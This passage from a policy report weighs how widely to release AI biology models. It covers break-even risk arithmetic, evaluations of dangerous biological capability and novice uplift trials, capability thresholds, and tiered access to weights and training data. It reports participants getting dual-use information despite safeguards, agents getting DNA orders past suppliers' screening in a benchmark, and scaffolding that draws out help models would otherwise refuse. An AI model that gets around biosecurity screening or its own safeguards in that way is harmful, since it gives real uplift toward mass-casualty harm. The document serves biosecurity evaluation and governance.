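Suppose, using invented numbers, that opening a model to everyone would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine, and that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The break-even point is the added yearly risk of catastrophe at which expected deaths equal lives saved. Here it is 10,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.1%. If opening the model adds less risk than that, it saves lives on average.

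But the developer can also offer trusted access. Suppose that this keeps 90% of the benefit, because vetted laboratories do most of the useful work, and, for simplicity, that it adds no risk. Trusted access then saves 9,000 lives a year, and opening the model to everyone else saves only 1,000 more. The break-even risk for opening it to everyone is therefore 1,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.01%, a tenth of what it was without the option of trusted access.

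The table changes one input at a time.

| Invented example | Extra lives saved each year by opening up | Deaths in a catastrophe | Break-even added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: trusted access keeps 90% of the benefit | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01% |
| Trusted access keeps only 50% | 5,000 | 10 million | 0.05% |
| Trusted access keeps 99% | 100 | 10 million | 0.001% |
| Open access saves 100,000 lives a year in total | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1% |
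| A catastrophe kills 100,000 people | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| A catastrophe kills 1 billion people | 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.0001% |

Nobody knows how many lives AI-discovered drugs have saved, because none has been on the market long enough to save any. The share of the medical benefit that remains under trusted access is just as uncertain, but a developer could learn something about it by asking rejected applicants what they had wanted to do with the model.

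Data on natural epidemics give some guide to the number of deaths, but the average depends heavily on whether the rarest and worst epidemics are included. When Righetti left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, most estimates of the average fell from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

The added risk is the hardest input to estimate. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would want to cause an epidemic and on whether the viruses they could make would spread. These uncertainties multiply each other. In his model, if the laboratory success rate of science graduates rose to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also decided each year to try to cause an epidemic, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

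Righetti's estimate can be used to gauge how effective the safeguards on a public tier would have to be. Suppose that opening the invented model without safeguards caused all 12,000 of the additional deaths he estimates per year, while saving 1,000 lives. Safeguards would then have to prevent about 92% of those deaths for opening the model to do more good than harm. However, his range of uncertainty is very wide. At the low end, deaths would roughly equal lives saved even without safeguards, and at the high end, safeguards would have to prevent more than 99% of the deaths.

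This kind of uncertainty is a reason to stage a release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that opening its model adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it adds nothing. Opening the model immediately would save 1,000 lives a year but also cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, for an average net benefit of zero. If the developer learned which case was true during a year of trusted access, it could open the model only if that added no risk, and save an average of 900 lives a year from then on. Staging helps here only if the developer learns something about the risk during that year.

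### The case for wide access

People die when new drugs are delayed. If a laboratory starts a year late, its drug reaches patients a year late, however long clinical trials take. The best counterargument is that restricting a model does not delay everyone. Amgen and Moderna were among the first users of GPT-Rosalind, and companies like these can take a drug through trials. This argument is less convincing for early discoveries, many of which come from universities and small firms that may wait longer for access.

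A selection process that looks for established biologists would also miss some people who do useful work. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of an AI system, and they expect specialists in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on AI and biological weapons from the research organisation RAND, favours a compromise that combines large public data projects with tiers of access (quoted in Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Only the data most open to misuse would be limited to legitimate scientists. Whether this would satisfy the unexpected user depends on how narrow the restricted tier is. Fable 5's public tier was a poor substitute because its biology blocks were broad.

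Defenders also need capable models. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, and new drugs and vaccines against biological threats. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access, because public health agencies and vaccine makers are fairly easy to identify and check.

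### The case for restriction

A developer that restricts access too much can widen it a month later, having lost a month of benefit, but it may be unable to reverse a release that was too broad. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes this point about dangerous capabilities that people put online, and it applies most strongly to open weights. Even with hosted access, the developer cannot take back what a user has already learned or stop an epidemic that has started.

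Advocates of openness can rightly reply that the death of a patient waiting for a drug is also irreversible, and the break-even calculation counts deaths from delay and deaths from misuse equally. But the two mistakes differ in scale. In the invented example, a year of needless caution leads to 1,000 deaths, while opening the model too early could lead to 10 million.

Restricting a model also does little to prevent misuse once a rival offers an equally capable one without safeguards, but it still holds back the users who obey the rules. A developer should therefore weigh the benefits and risks again whenever a comparable model appears elsewhere.

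Some doubt that the danger is large enough to justify any of this. In 2024 an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that most of what language models could tell a non-expert was already available online, and that no deliberate use of disease had ever had a major effect on a conflict. The first point is weaker now that models outscore human experts on tests of biology knowledge. The historical record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about risks this small. At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic from a lone attacker in 50 years is about 7%. At 1% a year it would be about 40%, so 50 years without one would still be more likely than not.

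Another argument for restriction is that a pandemic would mostly kill people who never used the model and had no say in its release. Patients waiting for treatments have no say either, so restricting access can also harm outsiders. The developer, however, earns money from every additional customer and would bear only a small part of the damage from a pandemic, which gives it a reason to underestimate the risk. Someone with no stake in the sales should therefore check the developer's estimates before it widens access.

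## Testing language models and agents for dangerous biological ability

Developers and outside testers use tests that vary widely in cost and realism to estimate how much risk a model adds. The cheapest are sets of questions that a computer can mark. In other tests, a model has to work out why an experiment failed, or an agent operates design software. The most expensive are trials in which people do laboratory work, some with AI and some without, and testers compare how many in each group succeed. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on measuring which biology requests models refuse, describes such trials as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests on the model alone. Most release decisions therefore rest on the cheaper tests, so it matters how well those tests predict results in the laboratory.

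### Questions and troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best-known question sets, covers practical laboratory methods with dual-use potential and leaves out overtly hazardous material. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A later OpenAI model, which SecureBio tested before release, scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who took the test.

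A score like this shows that a model can supply knowledge a beginner would otherwise need a specialist for, but not that the beginner could use it. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

Testers also need questions that a model cannot have seen in training. The prediction test that OpenAI tried for GPT-6.2 uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Turner also describes a test in which the model must invent methods for computational biology and gets separate scores for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory, and 21 results are too few to distinguish models of similar ability.

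Troubleshooting tests get closer to laboratory work because they depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by doing experiments. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions per procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake.

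OpenAI ran this and five other risk tests on GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It compared the results with those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Correct a serious error in a published procedure | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | None given |
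| TroubleshootingBench | Correct a realistic error in an unpublished procedure | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | None given |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that need specialist experience | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting | Select the likely causes of a failed experiment and the fixes | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | None given |
| Protein-binding prediction | Pick out the proteins that bind from five similar candidates | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
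| DNA design | Beat a free design program | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

The tuned model's clearest gain was on TroubleshootingBench, where it correctly answered about 14 more of the 156 questions than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro closed more than half of that gap without any extra biology training. A developer that restricts a tuned model should therefore check what its public model can do when given more computing power.

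The tuned model did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI notes that it had not trained the model specifically on virology. OpenAI describes this as the only test where the tuned model fell behind, but the model also scored marginally lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design. Those two gaps amount to about one question in 108 and one design in 550, so they are probably noise, though OpenAI gave no margins of error.

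In these troubleshooting tests, an expert has already described what went wrong. At the bench, the user has to notice the problem and describe it well enough for the model to help, and even a perfect score does not measure whether the user can do this.

### Why OpenAI set a high bar for each step

In the protein-binding test, the model receives five similar proteins. Only one binds to the target, but OpenAI does not tell the model how many do. A standard structure-prediction program rates all five as promising, so the model cannot rely on choosing the one with the best predicted score. It gets four attempts and can use a computer and a web browser. OpenAI proposed 50% correct as its threshold for concern, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reached 3.13%.

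OpenAI chose a high level because of the compounding errors described earlier. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and it needs about 93% per step to succeed half the time. OpenAI therefore expects a real change in what people can do only once success at each step is fairly high.

This calculation assumes that a failed step ends the project. If people could try each step three times, a 50% chance per attempt would become 87.5% per step, and the ten-step project would succeed 26% of the time. A skilled user who could do eight of the steps reliably might need the model for only the other two, and with a 50% chance on each would finish one project in four. The 50% level is therefore better suited to a beginner who depends on the model throughout than to an expert who is stuck at one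 or two points.

The 3.13% score is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a model that predicts binding poorly may still be useful to someone who can test many candidates. In Anthropic's protein experiment, the Claude agents could submit many designs for laboratory testing, so they did not have to predict which ones would bind.

### Agents that use biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, argues that testers should assess agents and biological tools together. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes two ways the combination could be more dangerous than either part alone. An agent can make it easier for non-experts to use a biological tool by choosing the tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting its results. It can also increase the harm experts could cause by helping them design or optimise something they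 could not have produced otherwise. Testing a language model without tools could miss both effects.

SecureBio built a test of language models combined with biological AI models. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) ran it on 15 models in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. The agent must plan a dual-use redesign of a viral protein and then carry out eight steps on a computer, including finding the protein's structure, running a design tool and ranking the results. SecureBio kept the virus and the property being redesigned secret. Each model attempted each task ten times.

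Seven models refused every task. Of the other eight, only Gemini 3 Pro achieved a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. It succeeded every time on four of them, but only 30% of the time on the two that needed the most biological judgement. Multiplying its success rates gives about a 2.7% chance of completing the whole sequence. Every other model had at least one step that it failed in all ten attempts, so its estimated chance was zero.

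Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 researchers with experience in protein design or related fields. The researchers scored 0.55 out of 1 on planning, compared with 0.88 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.70 on ranking finished designs, compared with 0.92. They scored higher than the model on running the design tool, at 0.86 compared with 0.76. An agent could therefore help most with planning and interpretation, where people without long experience are likely to struggle.

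The real chance of completing the sequence could be higher or lower than 2.7%. SecureBio installed the software in advance and supplied correct answers from earlier steps where the agent needed them, which made the work easier. But each attempt allowed only one submission, while a real user could check the output and try again. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the scores measure how well the agent used the tools, not whether the designs would work.

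*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), another SecureBio test, includes some physical evidence. It tests agents on three tasks: writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA for assembly, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences, so success on the computer carried over to the laboratory for this narrow, automated job.

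Agents are weaker at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 tasks that the company Gamow Labs built from real drug discovery and genomics records, each cut off just before the laboratory made a decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, which was not necessarily the best choice, and each agent attempted each task only once.

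*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) assessed whether agents can choose and operate biological tools, and called for targeted testing of their design abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether coding agents can rebuild a biological tool from limited public information. AISI points out in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that success would undermine attempts to prevent misuse by keeping a tool closed.

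### Trials with people

None of these tests measures uplift directly, because none compares people working with a model to people working without one. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people to these two groups at random, so any large difference in results probably comes from the model.

Language models help novices considerably with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight test sets, and some problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so we can infer little about how the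 novices would compare with an expert who had a day. Assignment was also not fully random, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions.

Trials in a real laboratory have found much smaller or less certain effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no experience of laboratory work. They were asked to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless task that takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

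On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the group without ChatGPT, but one success on each attempt adds up to two. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

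The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such a trial. In an early version, ChatGPT often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended choosing a task that almost nobody could complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room for improvement. They also recommended dividing the task into parts that people could attempt separately.

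The largest published trial shows the risk of making the task too hard. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

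The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

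The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

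The on-screen trial used models of the same generation and found a fourfold improvement in accuracy. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is still a strong reason not to use novices' scores on a computer to predict what they can do in the lab. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a procedure may teach physical skills better than text does.

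A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates the idea that hands-on skill was the main barrier. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the right ones, but many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of the 60 completed the task.

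If 56 people had the right plan, the 12 who succeeded were about a fifth of them. If only 29 had it, they were 41%. If all 60 had started with the right plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. They would also still have had to produce the virus. But a better model can prevent people from choosing a wrong plan, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

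The Active Site result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about today's models. Both laboratory trials recruited only novices, so neither tested people with laboratory training, who could judge a model's advice more easily and would need less of it.

A large effect in a repeat trial would not imply an equally large increase in danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker would still need materials, a motive and a way to avoid discovery, none of which the trial measured.

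### Turning results into capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards, and it connects test results to a release decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out every step of making a threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

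Anthropic also separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, the lower level concerns people with a basic technical education, and the upper level concerns teams with expert support. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had a single level for misuse in this field, which applied when a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. This wording puts more weight on the damage and less on the user's education than Anthropic's does. The companies revise these policies often, so a comparison holds only for the versions compared.

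These definitions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High but not Critical, yet four of the six risk tests had no stated level of concern, and the model scored far below the stated level on the other two. OpenAI did not use a formula to turn the scores into the rating. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, approved the safeguards.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the wording. OpenAI's definition of High compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The AI company Reflection instead compared its Beam model with a rival model, Kimi K3. In a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus using one model or the other. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

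Comparing a new model with the previous one is a sensible way to measure what the new release would add, but it can miss a large increase that builds up over several releases. If each of five successive models is 1.3 times as helpful as the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the last model is 3.7 times as helpful as the original baseline. Developers should therefore report how each new model compares with both the previous model and the original baseline.

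Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have tried to make thresholds more precise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the test covers and how large an improvement matters. The researchers then tested an Amazon model before release with 527 non-experts, who wrote hypothetical attack plans in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved the model.

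One group planned without the model and a second planned with it. A third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second day. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the marking scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met that standard. The improvement in biological plans did not, although experts rated 19% of the model-assisted ones as containing expert-level instruction.

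Requiring both kinds of improvement reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. For example, a model that helps only with revising a plan would not meet this requirement. The revision test could also overstate the model's help, because no group revised its plans without the model, and some of any improvement could have come from a second day of work. Since nobody carried out the plans, the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

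The study shows how a threshold can affect a release. Amazon added training and content filters to address the radiological result, then reran the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. It reran the test before general release, when it could still change the model with little disruption to users.

### How testing goes wrong

Safeguards can make a capable model look weak. In the ABLE test, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the seven models that refused every task, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the two best performers. Because the newer models refused, the test did not measure their ability, which would be available to anyone who bypassed their safeguards or received access without them. Developers should give testers a version that does not refuse, to measure ability, and then separately test how well the public version's safeguards hold.

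Safeguards that lower a score do not necessarily stop a determined user. In the on-screen trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the safeguards.

Weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best performance, has a similar effect. In ABLE, Kimi K2 scored 0.48 on running the design tool, but many of its attempts ended early because it stopped without using the tools. When Cai and colleagues excluded those attempts, its score rose to 0.96, above the human experts' 0.86, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0.29 to 0.97. Simple software that told the model to continue might have removed much of the apparent weakness. Chan and colleagues note that such supporting software can also enable help that the model alone would refuse to give.

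People can also fail to get the best from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In the Active Site trial, participants had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Trials like these show what ordinary beginners achieve. To estimate the danger from a determined attacker, testers should also include people who are good at using the models.

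The slower a trial is, the older its models are by the time anyone can act on the results. Active Site finished its experiments in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The analysis of why the models had failed came out in November 2026, when OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but those trials will face the same delay.

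Developers can shorten the delay without repeating a whole trial. Rodriguez and colleagues identified where bad advice had held people back and checked whether newer models still gave it. A developer could do this for every new model in days and save the full laboratory trial for when the answers change substantially. If several of the old mistakes have disappeared, a reassuring result from the earlier trial should carry little weight in a decision to widen access.

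The developer also usually chooses which version of a model outside testers receive and when, and may change the model after they finish. To protect its independence, SecureBio publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate, forbids companies to train on its tests, and reserves the right to decline work if the protections against harmful use of a test are inadequate. It still cannot test a model, or a version without safeguards, that the company has not provided.

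Testers can also have financial ties to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design. In Amazon's study, company staff helped write and apply the criteria. Publishing the criteria in advance, as Active Site did with its main measure, makes it harder to adjust them to suit a result. Developers should also publish which version the testers received, whether its safeguards were on, how long the testers had, and what they asked for but did not get.

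## Choosing what to release: hosted access, model weights or training data

Test results give a developer some idea of how dangerous its model is. It then has to decide what to release before it chooses users, because checks on users only work while the developer controls the model. If the developer vets a thousand biologists and sends them the weights, one careless or dishonest recipient can pass a copy to someone who was never vetted.

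A developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall published weights, such as those of GPT-2. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) add that some version of a fully open model will probably always remain in circulation.

If a model is inexpensive to train, publishing its code and training data amounts to publishing its weights, because anyone with enough computing power can use them to train an equivalent model. Carter and Butchello accept that releasing only the code and data can still restrict access if training costs too much for most people, but training in biology is often affordable. Epoch AI had estimates of the computing used to train some of the models in its catalogue, and they ranged from about a day on a single graphics processor to runs costing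 millions of dollars. About 46% of the models in the catalogue have published training data, twice the share with published weights.

Releasing only the code gives away much less. The code shows how the model works, which may be enough for other scientists to judge the method, but the model has to be trained on data before it can do anything. A developer with private data can therefore publish its code and keep control of the trained model.

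Some arrangements fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights. A hosted service can let users train the model further on their own data without seeing the weights, and a protected computing environment can let approved users work with the weights but not download them. One US national laboratory lets nobody outside it use its detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the country. Instead, it runs the scenarios that federal agencies ask for and briefs them on the results. Each run needs so much computing that requests pile up, and few journals will publish results from a closed model.

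### Why design tools need outside controls

A language model can refuse a dangerous request because its wording often reveals what the user wants. A protein or genome model receives only a sequence or structure and returns another. Chan and colleagues point out that such models cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request, so a vaccine designer and an attacker who enter the same input get the same kind of output.

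The developer therefore has to put the controls outside the model. It can leave hazardous data out of the training set, screen inputs and outputs with separate software, or limit access. Screening works only while the developer hosts the tool, which is why Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential safeguard.

Lee and colleagues found that agents can now begin to operate design tools. Even so, many biologists could not install and run an open model, or could not afford the computers for it, but they could use a hosted version with a simple interface. Hosting can therefore bring in more legitimate users than open weights do, while still letting the developer see how they use the tool.

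Offering only hosted access hinders some research, because researchers often need the full model to reproduce a result, find errors or adapt it to a new problem. Carter and Butchello want developers to count these as legitimate reasons for access wherever possible.

### Matching the form of release to the risk

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels according to how much they could help someone cause harm, for example by making a pathogen more dangerous or harder to detect. Three features can raise a tool's level:

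- It learned from new experimental data instead of public data.
- It can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed them.
- It works across a wide range of organisms.

They then set requirements for users that depend on both the level and the form of access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
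|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to have it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
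| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above the lowest level, hosting a tool reduces the requirements by one step. A hosted level 3 tool, for instance, needs the same checks as the full version of a level 2 tool.

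Many gene therapies use adeno-associated virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Some patients are already immune to the virus, which can stop the treatment from working, so a tool that designs variants their immune systems will not recognise would be valuable. An attacker might also want a more dangerous virus to evade immunity. Carter and Butchello rate the tool as medium because it was trained on data from only one kind of virus and is unlikely to work on others.

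Suppose a university laboratory has built this tool. If it hosts the tool, it needs to know who each user is and that they belong to an institution with a legitimate interest. These checks would be enough for a hospital team that wants a few designs. Another research group that asks for the weights, perhaps to rebuild part of the model, would also have to give a reason, undergo a more thorough identity check and agree to a licence that forbids passing the model on.

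Now suppose the laboratory retrains the tool on many families of viruses and confirms its designs in experiments. The tool might then belong at level 4, because it is broader and better validated. The laboratory can ask users of the hosted version why they want to use it before letting them continue. But it can do little about groups that already have the earlier weights, and those groups could do similar training themselves. A developer should therefore set the level by what a capable recipient could turn the tool into, as well as by what it does on the day of release.

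This matters most at level 2. A broad genome model has one of the features that raise a tool's level, but Carter and Butchello's example of low risk is such a model that nobody has validated in a laboratory. Someone else could validate it after release. It would be safer to host a broad model until its developer has tested it, and only then consider sharing the weights.

The levels also depend on judgement, because no formula turns a tool's features into a rating. Carter and Butchello recommend involving biosecurity experts but acknowledge that many developers have no access to them. They offer the framework as a starting point and expect the criteria to change. The framework covers only tools that run on a computer, and they say a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

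### Which tools are dangerous enough to restrict

The most systematic attempt to find the dangerous tools is the *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. The researchers collected 1,131 tools from the scientific literature and expert suggestions, found 367 that might have leading capabilities, and chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks and designs. They then assessed each of the 57 for its maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse.

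RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed 57 tools chosen from among the most advanced. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. Because the sample covered only advanced tools, the share of dangerous ones among all biology tools is probably much lower than 13 in 57. A policy that restricted only the tools of real concern would leave most tools unrestricted.

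Many of the tools of concern are already public. Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the most dangerous group (61.5%) were fully open source. However, availability appears to have counted towards a tool's rating, which would push open tools into that group. The index also showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, which is more informative. If developers had weighed the danger when deciding how open to make their tools, the more dangerous ones should have been harder to get.

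An index like this goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory to track new tools continuously. It is also building a calculator that will let developers enter a model's characteristics and release plans and get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, but it could still help a small laboratory without a biosecurity expert.

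### What developers do now

Few developers document any risk assessment before release. Epoch AI found one for only 2.5% of the 1,196 models in its catalogue, or about 30 models. Of those, 60% were leading language models, and only about a dozen were more specialised systems. Only 2.3% of models in the catalogue had documented tests for dangerous abilities.

These figures probably make the field look more careless than it is. Many of the tools would be level 1, where a developer might reasonably spend ten minutes on the question and write nothing down. Pharmaceutical companies also keep many tools private, and Epoch AI could see little of what they do. But the catalogue includes tools that predict the properties of pathogens, for which a written assessment is a modest expectation. Epoch AI uses a form of staged release too, publishing the catalogue without its details on safeguards, which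 researchers with a legitimate interest can request.

Some developers combine hosted access with a limited release of model weights. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and lets people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation download the weights. This closely matches Carter and Butchello's requirements for a level 2 tool. EvolutionaryScale offered its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly released a smaller version for academic research. Both companies also had commercial reasons to limit access, and Carter and Butchello note that developers often consider such reasons along with security when deciding what to release.

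EvolutionaryScale also removed certain viral and other pathogen sequences from the training data for the open version of ESM3. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, did something similar with Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA. It left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the data made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the effects of changes in viruses that infect humans.

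The effect of excluding data may not last once the weights are public. Researchers who trained Evo 2 further on viral data restored some of the missing ability, though Chan and colleagues describe the result as modest. Testers also got ESM3 to reproduce known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts. A newer technique alters the weights to make further training less effective, but informed attackers still recovered some of the ability. Excluding data is therefore a useful extra safeguard on a hosted model, where the developer also controls further training. On an open model, it mainly makes misuse harder, and only slightly harder if the missing data are easy to find.

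### Restricting the data instead

If people can use public data to restore an ability missing from a model, another option is to restrict the data before anyone trains on them. Bloomfield, Berke and others proposed this in *Science* in February 2026. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the idea to a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data.

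The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name echoes the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything outside the levels below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
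| 2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential change hosts, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance, and the closest monitoring |

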